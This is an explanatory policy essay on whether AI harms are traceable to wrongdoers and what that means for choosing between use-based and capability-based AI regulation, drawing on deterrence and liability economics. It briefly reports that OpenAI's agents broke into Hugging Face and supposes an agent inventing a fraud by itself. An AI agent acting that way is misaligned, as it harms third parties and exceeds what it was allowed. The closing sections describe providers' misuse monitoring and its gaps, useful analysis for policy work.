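# Tracing AI harms to those responsible, and the choice between regulating uses and regulating capabilities

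## Use-based rules, capability-based rules and what it takes to trace a harm

People use artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate voices, write fraudulent emails, search software for weaknesses and fill social media with fake opinions. Governments can punish or restrict the harmful act, as they already do with fraud by letter or telephone, or they can restrict the AI models themselves by telling the companies that build them what to test, what safeguards to add and who should have access. Punishment depends on finding whoever did the harm, while a restriction on the model can work even if nobody finds that person. The choice between these kinds of law therefore depends partly on how often, and how reliably, investigators can trace an AI-assisted harm back to someone.

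American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the press calls all of it "AI legislation". Colorado's act on biased automated decisions and California's act on catastrophic risk have little in common beyond that label. It helps to sort laws by their trigger, meaning the fact that makes a law apply.

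### What triggers the rule

A use-based rule regulates what people do with AI. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US federal law, makes it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. The law applies whether the image came from a large company's product or from a free program on a home computer.

A capability-based rule applies because of what a model can do, whoever is using it. Capability is hard to measure, so such rules often rely on a proxy, usually training compute (the amount of calculation used to build the model). Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. One duty, quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, because a thief who obtains a model's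 parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the maker's safeguards. A company with poor security breaches this duty even if nobody steals the model, so the regulator only has to find the company, which is easier than tracing a criminal.

An entity-based rule applies to AI developers according to what kind of company they are. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes one whose sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper compares AI with banking, where regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure inside it can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.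 Thresholds for models also become outdated. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have made developers of the largest models plan against mass-casualty harms. It would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from the same year that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are equally critical of use-based rules. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, credit or insurance. On their reading, a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

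HB 1709 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act are both use-based, but they pose different tracing problems. The Texas bill covered banks, insurers and employers, which are easy to identify and locate and hold licences that can be revoked. The federal act covers anyone, including people who hide. Poor tracing is therefore a serious problem for general prohibitions like the federal act, but hardly a problem for conditions on known organisations. Statutes also mix their triggers. SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk, places its main duties on "large frontier developers", a category defined partly by the model and partly by the firm.

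### One phone call and five links

In an invented case, Margaret, a retired teacher, answers a call and hears her grandson's voice. The caller says he has hit a cyclist, the police are holding him and he needs $18,000 within the hour. She sends it, which empties her account. A stranger made the voice with a cloning model, using a few seconds of video from the grandson's public profile. By evening the money has been transferred onward.

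Tracing the call back through the AI requires five links, which together make up the tracing chain. First, someone must recognize the harm as wrongdoing. Second, someone must show that AI played a part. Third, investigators must find the provider (the company that ran the model and could log requests to it) and the account that made the request. Fourth, they must identify the person or body behind the account. Fifth, that person or body must be within reach of a sanction.

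Margaret notices the harm easily because she rings her grandson and finds him at home. Other harms are harder to notice. For example, a reader who sees forty accounts post the same opinion may never suspect that one person runs them all.

It is harder to show that the caller used AI. There is no recording of the call. Margaret can say that the voice sounded exactly like him, but she would say the same if a good mimic had called on a bad line and frightened her. If she had let the call go to voicemail, an expert could run a detector on the file to estimate the probability that the voice was AI-generated, with some risk of a false alarm.

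Even if she has the file, investigators need to know which company's model produced the voice, and that company needs to have kept a record. If the stranger used an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, no provider monitored its use or kept a record, so better detective work would not help.

Even identifying an account may not identify the person behind it, since the account could be in the name on a stolen card. Curl and Rozenshtein note that malicious users can automate anonymous accounts, route their traffic through foreign servers or hide behind encryption. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), describes the same problem from the victim's side. The owner of an attacked server has a log of the requests, and the target of a romance scam has a persona and a long conversation, but neither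 has any direct way to connect what they saw to the agent's operator.

The remaining problem is reach. Investigators may know exactly who the caller is and where he lives, but he may be in a country that will not hand him over. If he lives nearby, he may be judgment-proof, meaning that he cannot pay the damages he would owe. He could still go to prison, but Margaret would not get her money back.

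The chance that the whole chain holds is p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5, where p1 is the chance that someone notices the harm, p2 is the chance that someone then shows AI's part in it, and so on. If each of these were 80 per cent, a made-up figure, the chance that the whole chain holds would be about 33 per cent.

But a police officer looking into Margaret's loss would probably start with the bank account that received the $18,000 and the telephone number used to call her, rather than with the AI. Either might lead to the caller without help from a voice-cloning company. The officer would then not have to prove that AI was used or find its provider, and at the same invented odds, the three remaining links would all hold about 51 per cent of the time. So even if investigators rarely manage to trace AI output, they may still be able to trace fraudsters.

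### Prosecuting the caller and suing the developer

The shortcut exists because an ordinary fraud law does not mention AI. A prosecutor has to prove, roughly, that the caller deliberately lied to Margaret to get her money, not whether he cloned the voice or did an impression. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and so has an interest in how they are regulated, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, and lawmakers do not create separate rules for how to make hammers. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that a person's duty stays the same when the tool changes, so a lawyer must check citations whether they come from a legal database or a language model. A legislature can lose this advantage by writing AI into the definition of an offence, since prosecutors must then also prove the part AI played.

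If Margaret sues the company that developed the cloning model, she has to show that AI generated the voice and that the AI was this company's model. She also has to show that the company was at fault in some way the law recognises, that the fault caused her loss, and usually that the company could have foreseen harm of this kind.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why those last steps tend to go badly for claimants. The law is generally reluctant to blame the makers of general-purpose products with substantial lawful uses for what customers do with them. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone. Claims become harder still if a second firm fine-tuned the model (trained it further for its own purposes) before the stranger got to it. Under American product law, a component's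 supplier is liable only if the component itself was defective, if the integration made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. To apply that test, a court must be able to tell the component from the product. Fine-tuning alters the model itself, so the court would have to work out who changed what and which change mattered, which would be slow and expensive.

By contrast, a regulator can enforce the European duty to keep a model secure without knowing about Margaret, the voicemail or the stranger. Poor tracing therefore hinders lawsuits against developers at least as much as it hinders prosecutions of users, but it does not affect the duties that developers owe before any harm occurs. The case for capability-based rules has to rest on those duties.

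### Three questions that go by the name of attribution

Writers on AI law use "attribution" for at least three questions, and Margaret's case shows how far apart they are.

In one sense, attribution means linking a harm to the person or body responsible, with a stated degree of confidence. Curl and Rozenshtein use the word this way when they warn that hidden users make attribution "expensive or impossible".

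Attributing a harm to AI can also mean that AI made a difference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats whether it did as the central question about human misuse and expresses it as a formula: C_eff = f(C_user, C_AI, X). C_user is what the person could do alone, C_AI is the capability of the AI, X stands for other conditions, and C_eff is what the person can do with help. The gap between C_eff and C_user is what matters. It is very small for a practised mimic who cloned the voice to save effort, but large for a man who does not speak Margaret's language and could not have committed the crime without AI. Wang and colleagues use "attributable" in this sense when they reserve model-level rules for risks "attributable to the existence and configuration of the technology". The case for controlling models depends on this gap, since taking away a tool that made no difference would not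 prevent the harm.

Evidence alone cannot settle who should be legally responsible for the harm. The stranger should be, but perhaps so should the bank that passed an unusual transfer, or the company that let a customer clone a voice without checking for consent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) starts from the principle that people answer for what they control, and points out that AI acting on its own can break the link between control and responsibility. Suppose the stranger had only told an agent to raise money, and the agent had come up with the fraud by itself. Investigators might identify him with certainty, but a court would still have to decide how far he was responsible for the fraud. Conversely, a legislature can make the bank repay Margaret even if nobody ever learns who rang her.

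### The argument from poor tracing

With these distinctions in place, the argument that poor tracing favours controls on models can run as follows.

1. A prohibition on harmful use works only where someone can identify the wrongdoer and a court can reach them.
2. For some serious kinds of AI-assisted harm, the wrongdoers are often anonymous, foreign or too diffuse for that.
3. Some controls on models, on access to them or on computing power take effect without anyone identifying the wrongdoer.
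4. Such controls would keep the capability from a worthwhile share of wrongdoers, who could not simply get it elsewhere.
5. The cost to legitimate users is smaller than the harm avoided, and no other identifiable party could prevent that harm more cheaply.
6. So, for those kinds of harm, lawmakers should rely more on capability-based controls.

Curl and Rozenshtein write that traditional enforcement "requires identifiable defendants within a jurisdiction". They say that chokepoints become more valuable when offenders are foreign adversaries, anonymous individuals or autonomous systems, or when no single defendant is responsible for a diffuse harm. A chokepoint is a piece of concentrated infrastructure that a government can control even when it cannot control the people who use it.

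Their chokepoints, however, are chips and cloud computing. One firm, ASML, supplies all of the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories use, and a busy chip can serve only one customer at a time, but a model is a file that people can copy. It is therefore fairly safe to extend the argument from chips to a model that stays on its provider's servers, and very unsafe to extend it to one that anybody can download. Ball and Ramakrishnan face the same difficulty with entity-based rules. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the leading ones, a rule for the biggest spenders will not cover those models, and they admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the rest.

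Curl and Rozenshtein use "diffuse" to mean harm with no single culprit, but a harm can also have no single victim. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk disclosures that companies file with the United States securities regulator. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Their explanation is that when a harm falls on everyone, no one person is able to hold the company to account. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. These findings cover what firms tell investors, not how often police catch anyone, but they suggest that tracing a diffuse harm may fail at the first step, when somebody has to notice it and complain.

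Curl and Rozenshtein argue that upstream controls burden beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. These controls apply to the model, its developer or its computing power before any harmful act, without information about what the user is doing. Limits on chips hold back medical research and climate modelling along with weapons work, and a model that discusses virology in detail may help with a weapon or a vaccine. Upstream controls suit harms that are recognisable without context, such as child sexual abuse material, which is their example. They suit misinformation badly, because a clip that is a lie in one place may be satire in another. The premise about cost could therefore hold for one kind of harm and fail for another.

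The paper does not draw this conclusion either. It declines to advocate particular policies, though it leans towards strengthening defences. It also provides a basis for the main rival argument. It describes marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks as the last major chokepoint before a harm occurs, and argues that the law should in general place responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. For deliberate misuse, that party may be the user. If nobody can find the user, the next candidate need not be the model's developer. Margaret's bank, for example, could have held a large payment to an unfamiliar account until the next morning. But across billions of transactions, even a low error rate would stop millions of innocent ones.

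### The case for regulating use

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who heads the company Answer.AI, made the case for use-based rules to California's lawmakers while they were considering SB 1047. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, likened an AI model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody does harm with it. He argued that if the law makes the maker liable anyway, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to make general-purpose tools. He expected safety to suffer as well, since open publication lets more people find faults, and concentration in a few firms creates single points of failure. He wanted lawmakers to regulate applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure instead. A few weeks later Howard (2024), in *What policy makers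 need to know about AI*, advised legislating for systems rather than models, and then learned that the bill's original definition of AI had been aimed at systems.

The analogy with word processors weakens as AI adds more to what a person could do unaided. Howard's high-risk areas are hospitals, courts and utilities, which cannot disappear, so holding them to account for harmful use is realistic. But Howard's submission has no method for finding Margaret's caller, who can disappear.

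"Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use", an article in IEEE Spectrum of February 2026, proposes identity checks on operators and tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later alteration. These would make it easier to link an act to an account and an account to a person. For a model that customers reach over the internet, the provider is the natural choice to run the checks and keep the logs. Regulating use can therefore end up placing duties on providers, and it still gives regulators little control over a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

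Apart from tracing, Wang and colleagues argue that a model's technical properties are poor guides to harm. Using a model to write children's stories, legal documents or computer code raises different risks, and what these uses share is mostly technical, such as the model's size and training compute. Lawmakers like these properties because they are easy to measure, but a compute threshold may miss a misinformation bot that needed little compute and cover a climate model. It also encourages evasion. European law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA, and seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that scramble genes at random, with risks that may be as great or greater. Testing a model's capabilities before release does not easily solve these problems, because results change with fine-tuning and prompting. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) asks how anyone could predict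 what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the system passed its test.

Even so, Wang and colleagues allow rules on models as a last resort. They grant that a remedy after the event may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible harm, and that lawmakers may then want to make something "impossible rather than merely illegal". They set three conditions: technology-neutral rules must be demonstrably impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and due to the technology, and the rule's benefits must outweigh the harm it does. Evidence that investigators seldom find the people behind some kind of harm would help show that technology-neutral rules are impractical. It would not be enough alone, because such rules can bind not only wrongdoers but also banks, carriers and platforms, which are easy to find.

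## How the chance of catching the wrongdoer affects which rule works better

A law against harmful use works largely by threat, and the threat weakens as the odds of escape improve. The standard economic account is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from anything else he could do with the same time and money. Call his gain g, the chance that he ends up with a sanction p, and the cost of that sanction to him S. If he is indifferent to risk and has no better use for his time, he expects to come out ahead by g − pS, so the law deters him when

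pS ≥ g.

Suppose a fraudster takes $100,000 from a stranger. In this example, whose odds are invented, there is a 0.3 chance that the victim realises and reports the fraud, a 0.1 chance that investigators then identify the fraudster, and a 0.1 chance that a court can reach him. The chance that he is sanctioned is therefore p = 0.003, so the sanction would have to be about $33 million for his expected loss to match his gain. If he has hidden the proceeds and owns $50,000 that a court could seize, his expected loss is $150.

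Somewhat better detective work would make little difference. If one of the 0.1 chances doubled, the required sanction would still be about $17 million. Even if the court could also recover the stolen $100,000, so that the fraudster stood to lose $150,000, the fraud would pay unless his chance of a sanction was at least two in three.

### Heavier penalties

If only the product pS in Becker's condition matters, a government can let p fall, raise S in proportion, and spend less on police and courts without increasing crime. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy combines a chance of conviction close to zero with an enormous penalty. He noted that English-speaking countries tended toward this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. On this view, governments should respond to hard-to-trace AI fraud with longer sentences, and rules about models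 are irrelevant.

The remedy soon becomes impractical. Hardly any fraudsters have $33 million, so the penalty would have to be prison. Becker measures the cost of prison to the offender as lost earnings plus the value of lost freedom. If a fraudster would pay $200,000 to avoid a year in prison, a sentence equivalent to $33 million would be about 167 years.

People also seem to respond more to the likelihood of a penalty than to its size. Becker reported this as a common opinion among people with experience of the courts, and noted that in his theory it implies offenders like risk. Someone who likes risk prefers a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 to a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000, although the average loss is the same. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin restates the findings of his 2013 review, which narrow this opinion from the likelihood of a penalty to the likelihood of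 being caught. He concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people, and that the severity of the punishment matters much less.

Nagin relies on five studies of the threat of prison. In one, Raphael and Ludwig examined a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent gun offenders with felony records to federal courts, where sentences were far longer, and found no apparent effect. Lee and McCrary searched Florida crime records for a drop in offending at 18, when adult penalties begin, and found almost none. Hjalmarsson found that young men thought jail for car theft became more likely at the age of majority, by 5.2 percentage points on average, but found no convincing evidence that they behaved differently. Helland and Tabarrok, however, found that arrest rates in California were about 20 per cent lower among people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence. The cost of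 the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines, and found that the near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail got many of them to pay. Nagin infers that most of a sentence's deterrent effect comes from its first months, and that adding years to a long sentence deters little or no further crime.

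None of the five studies involved offenders abroad with a three-in-a-thousand chance of a sanction, so applying them to online fraud takes some extrapolation, though in the expected direction. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's review, ranks the certainty of getting caught far above the punishment and adds that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A legislature should not expect much deterrence from doubling a sentence few offenders have heard of, for a crime they expect to get away with. NSI (2024), a later review, ranks the speed of punishment second, after likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin is more guarded about speed, which is hard to measure, and points out that a person facing prison may sensibly want to get it over with.

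Nagin also divides the certainty of punishment into stages, similar to the links of the tracing chain, and warns that the same improvement may deter more at one stage than at another. A person can lose friends, standing and work through arrest alone, whatever a court does later. Identifying a local offender may therefore deter others even if the prosecution fails. It is less clear that being publicly named would worry an offender whose neighbours commit the same kind of offence.

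### Precautions before the harm or payment after it

Some AI harm will come from carelessness rather than from deliberate acts like fraud. For careless harm, the usual choice is between liability, which makes people pay for harm they have done, and regulation, which requires them to take precautions in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether they would be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

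Liability makes good use of knowledge when the people who run an activity understand it better than officials do, because it lets them choose the precautions. It also tends to be cheap, since courts act only after something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012) later argued that this saving is a reason for courts to examine conduct more closely than inspectors do. The other two considerations, whether the wrongdoer can pay and whether anyone will sue, favour regulation because it doesn't depend on either.

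The judgment-proof problem arises when a wrongdoer can't pay in full for the harm they cause. In Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a person with $30,000 faces possible liability of $100,000 and behaves as if it were only $30,000. He takes too few precautions, and he has little reason to insure, because 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards the $70,000 he would never have to pay himself. Companies can be in the same position, such as Shavell's example of a utility with assets of $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. A small AI developer whose model could contribute to a disaster is in much the same position, even if it is easy to identify.

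Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combined the chance of escaping suit and the inability to pay in one expression. A party spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, a(x), falls as x rises. The harm is h, the party's assets are y, and q is the chance that anyone sues. Society would want the party to minimise x + a(x)h. The party actually minimises

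x + a(x) · q · min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. With the fraudster's odds and assets, a careless firm that might do $100,000 of damage would treat the accident as costing it 0.003 × $50,000, which is $150 again. It would not spend $200 on a safeguard that was certain to prevent the accident.

The regulator in this model cannot see how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. As a result, the safest parties spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little. Shavell proves that regulation still does better than liability if q or y is low enough, or if the parties are sufficiently alike. When liability is moderately weak, it is best to use both. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of a suit still leads the more dangerous parties to take more care than the standard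 requires. When q or y is very low, adding liability to regulation has no further benefit.

Shavell's examples of a low q are health and environmental harms, which can be hard to trace to a source or spread thinly over many people. This is close to the argument from poor tracing, but in Shavell's model parties must meet the standard before they may carry on the activity. A regulator can enforce that on a factory, which can hardly avoid inspection, but not on a fraudster who downloads a model without applying for a permit. The theory therefore supports regulating someone the government can find, and that could be Margaret's bank as easily as the developer of the voice-cloning model.

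The choice between them may depend partly on who knows the risk. The bank can see a large payment going to an unfamiliar account, and the developer can learn from tests what its model can do. An extension of Shavell's model assumes that the regulator knows part of the risk that the parties do not, which strengthens the case for regulation if the parties underestimate the risk. A government with secret intelligence about weapons programmes could have that advantage over AI developers, but it is unlikely to have it over banks in cases of ordinary fraud.

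Another possibility is to charge for risk in advance. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, imagines a firm with $100,000 whose work carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. The firm couldn't pay for the damage, but it could pay a tax equal to the expected harm, $10,000. This tax would not require tracing harm to the firm, but whoever set it would have to know the chance of harm, which is hard to estimate for a new AI model.

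### Charging the maker for what customers do

If the user has no money or has disappeared, a court could make the company that made the tool pay. Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, analysed when that makes sense for products such as guns, cars and fertiliser. If customers can pay for the harm they do, Hay and Spier would leave the whole liability with them, since they will then be careful and demand safe products. If customers cannot pay and are all much alike, the best strict-liability rule makes the manufacturer pay whatever they cannot. The manufacturer then has a reason to design a safer product, and the price rises to reflect the expected harm, so people buy less of it. Hay and Spier note that similar results would hold for customers who have money but are unlikely to be held liable because the harm is hard to trace to them.

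Holding the manufacturer liable can work badly when customers differ. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every hundred buyers, 99 do no harm and value the product at $12.99, while the other does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. None of them could pay damages, and the manufacturer cannot tell them apart. If only customers are liable, the price is $10, everybody buys, and society gains $296.02 per hundred buyers. If the manufacturer is liable, it has to charge $13 to cover an average of $3 of harm per sale, and the harmless buyers won't pay that much. Only the harmful buyer is left, so the price has to rise to $310, and society gains one cent.

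Hay and Spier chose numbers that make the outcome depend on a single cent. If the harmless buyers had valued the product at $20, they would have kept buying it. The example also counts the harmful buyer's $310.01 as a benefit to society, which is strange if he is a criminal. But the rule still does worse without that benefit, because society loses $13.99 per hundred buyers when everyone buys and $310 when only the criminal does.

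The difficulty arises with general-purpose AI because it has many harmless users who may not be willing to pay much more. A provider that could recognise dangerous customers would avoid the difficulty by turning them away or charging them more. A developer that gives its model away has no price to raise, so it would mainly respond to liability by making the model safer or not publishing it. None of this helps a victim who, like Margaret, may be unable to show whose model caused the harm.

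### Blaming the wrong party

Becker's p covers only the punishment of actual offenders. Investigators also accuse innocent people, which is unjust and can weaken deterrence. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) studied this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with cyberattacks between states in mind. They distinguish three errors: the defender can perceive an attack that never happened (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure), or blame the wrong attacker (a misidentification).

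A potential attacker in their model compares the gain from attacking with how much attacking raises its chance of retaliation. Suppose a state would face a 12 per cent chance of retaliation if it attacked, and a 10 per cent chance because of false alarms if nobody did. Only the difference of two percentage points deters it. The condition for deterrence in Becker's notation becomes (p − p₀)S ≥ g, where p₀ is the chance of punishment when no attack takes place.

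The defender must also decide whether to retaliate. It gains y by retaliating against the right party and incurs an extra penalty of 1 if it hits an innocent one, so it retaliates only if y is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. If y is 0.4, the defender must be more than 60 per cent sure that the suspect is guilty.

How sure an investigator can be about who carried out an attack depends on who else might have done it. If the evidence fits every capable party equally well and all are equally inclined to attack, each suspect is 50 per cent likely to be guilty when there are two, and about 3 per cent likely when there are thirty. An AI tool that lets many more people carry out an attack could therefore make each of them less likely to be punished, even if forensic methods did not get worse.

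Attackers can also hide behind one another. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a natural suspect because of its earlier hack of Sony Pictures. Defenders can also blame the wrong country when no one is trying to frame it. In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders in military networks, traced them to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq, with which the United States was close to armed conflict. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

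Better attribution usually helps, but Baliga and colleagues prove that it can backfire. Suppose the evidence in a hundred attacks points to the same suspect, who is guilty of 70 of them. A defender who needs 60 per cent confidence retaliates every time. A new forensic test then proves guilt in 50 of the cases. The suspect is guilty of only 20 of the other 50, so confidence in those cases falls to 40 per cent and the defender does not retaliate. The suspect avoids wrongful retaliation in 30 cases, but the chance of retaliation when the suspect is guilty falls from 100 to about 71 per cent. Detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can also backfire, because the extra cases make clues that used to point to one party less conclusive.

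Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model. So does missing attacks that would otherwise have been blamed on the wrong party, which means that a missed attack weakens deterrence less than a misattributed one. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an article by the same three economists for general readers, advised retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not.

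Unlike a state, a criminal court has to follow a standard of proof that everyone knows in advance. Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires much more than 60 per cent confidence, which protects innocent suspects but lowers p, the chance of catching the wrongdoer. A capability-based rule avoids this trade-off because it can be applied without accusing anyone of the attack, but legitimate users lose access or face delays.

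### Attackers whom no sanction deters

Some people would attack even if they were certain to be caught (p = 1), because no realistic S would make pS as large as g. They may expect to die in the attack, or value its success above everything they could lose. Hay and Spier mention such customers and suggest that a higher price might make a dangerous product too expensive for them.

Tracing still has some use against attackers whom punishment is unlikely to deter. An arrest stops the next attack, and laws against preparing an attack allow police to step in before the first one. But if a single attack could kill thousands of people, identifying the attacker afterwards comes too late to help the victims and does little to discourage others like him. Restricting the capability limits what an attacker can do, whatever his motives. Its weakness is that a determined attacker is also the person most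 likely to look for another model without the restriction.

### When a capability-based rule is worth adding

All of this can go into one comparison. Let H be the harm that some kind of misuse would do in a year if no rule addressed it, and let d be the share that use-based rules prevent. That leaves (1 − d)H. If a capability-based rule would prevent a share r of what is left, at a total cost C that includes lost legitimate use, it is worth adding when

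r(1 − d)H > C.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that the rule would cost $150 million a year and stop 30 per cent of the harm that use-based rules don't prevent. If H is $1 billion, the rule is worth its cost only if use-based rules prevent less than half of the harm. If H is $100 billion, it is worth its cost even if they prevent 95 per cent, because it would stop $1.5 billion of the remaining $5 billion.

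| Yearly harm without any rule (H) | Most the capability-based rule could save (d = 0) | Worth adding if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $30 million | never |
| $1 billion | $300 million | 0.50 |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | 0.95 |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | 0.995 |

The severity of a harm can therefore matter more than the chance of tracing whoever caused it. At these values of r and C, a harm of less than $500 million a year does not justify the rule, even if police catch nobody and use-based rules prevent nothing. A very large harm justifies it even if police are excellent at catching wrongdoers. For harms between these extremes, the rule is justified only if tracing is poor enough.

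H must be the expected harm over the same period as the cost, so a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of damage but has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year counts as $1 billion, which brings the threshold for d back down to one half. The result then depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance is one in a thousand, H is $100 million and the rule fails at any d. A government might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster from which a country could not recover, but the inequality does not include that judgement.

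The chance of catching someone is also not enough to estimate d, because harm that banks prevent under use-based duties counts towards d whether or not anyone finds the offender. Arrests do more against frequent offenders than one would expect from a low p. Someone who commits 300 frauds in a year, each with an independent 0.003 chance of a sanction, has about a 59 per cent chance of at least one sanction. Prison would then stop him for a while, even though the chance of a sanction for any single fraud was too low to deter him.

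The share r can also fall as use-based rules improve, because the people those rules still fail to stop will tend to be more skilled and determined, and better able to steal a restricted model or find a substitute. A rule that would have stopped 30 per cent of all offenders may stop a much smaller share of these, so r = 0.3 is probably too high when d is 0.95.

The $150 million could instead go to investigators or to checks on payments. This would prevent more harm than the capability-based rule if it raised d by more than r(1 − d). That threshold is 15 percentage points when d is 0.5 and only 1.5 when d is 0.95. However, the 1.5 points might be harder to gain than the 15, since the offenders still at large would be those who had already evaded existing efforts to catch them.

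## Tracing an act to an account through AI providers' records

Extra investigators help only if they can reach the evidence, which is usually split between two parties after an AI-assisted attack. The victim can see what was done, but the AI provider holds the record of the model session, including the instructions, the model's replies and the account behind them. The victim does not know which provider to ask, and a provider that receives a complaint still has to work out which of its many sessions at that hour to look at. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the two companies identified the culprit only after connecting their separate investigations.

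Investigators can already trace an act to an account in a single case by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. *Who Owns This Agent?* argues that they cannot do this for thousands of cases, because each needs its own inquiry across several organisations, while one operator can run many agents at once. That is plausible, though the paper supports it with an analogy to software flaws. Reports of these flaws rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and the US agency that analyses them fell further behind even while processing more than ever.

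### What providers record and how long they keep it

Businesses usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. By default, OpenAI logs API customers' prompts and the model's responses to watch for abuse, along with the outputs of classifiers, programs that pick out suspicious requests. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or someone needs protection from harm. The same limit applies to computer-generated speech. If Margaret's caller had made the grandson's voice with a service that followed the same rule, and she went to the police six weeks later, the record would probably be gone.

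Anthropic keeps records of flagged sessions longer than records of ordinary ones. According to its developer documentation, *API and data retention*, the company does not store API conversations by default. It stores them for 30 days for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and may keep flagged sessions for up to two years. For consumer accounts, it also keeps classifiers' scores on flagged chats for up to seven years. But a fraudster's request for a polite letter about an unpaid invoice may never trigger a classifier, in which case the longer retention periods would not apply.

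Many businesses want the provider to keep nothing, and both companies offer contracts for "zero data retention". In June 2026, Anthropic made an exception for its most capable models and began to require 30 days of storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that storage is needed because the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many small tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern.

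The rule lasted less than three months in its original form. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, law firms and healthcare companies objected that they could not hand over confidential data, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. Anthropic then offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5.1 until it had a replacement ready. Under the replacement, logs can stay in the customer's cloud account, Anthropic's software scans them for signs of misuse, and warnings go to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

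These designs should work well when an employee or a thief misuses a company's account, because the company will want to know. They are weaker when the customer is the wrongdoer, since the customer then holds the evidence and receives the warning. OpenAI could still cut off the account in response to an alert. It also reserves the right to store and read a particular customer's flagged content to investigate a severe risk, but it has to tell that customer in writing beforehand, which would alert a guilty one.

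### From a flagged session to a suspected group

OpenAI regularly publishes reports on misuse that it has stopped. To investigate, the company starts with suspicious activity in one account, looks for other accounts that behave similarly, and compares their output with material that has appeared elsewhere. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes how the company banned a cluster of accounts used to write comments and draw cartoons criticising American technology policy. The users connected through VPNs, which hide a user's network address, but wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, and OpenAI judged that they were probably in China.

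Users also tell a model things they would hide from their victims. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose users asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed the precautions their group was taking against discovery.

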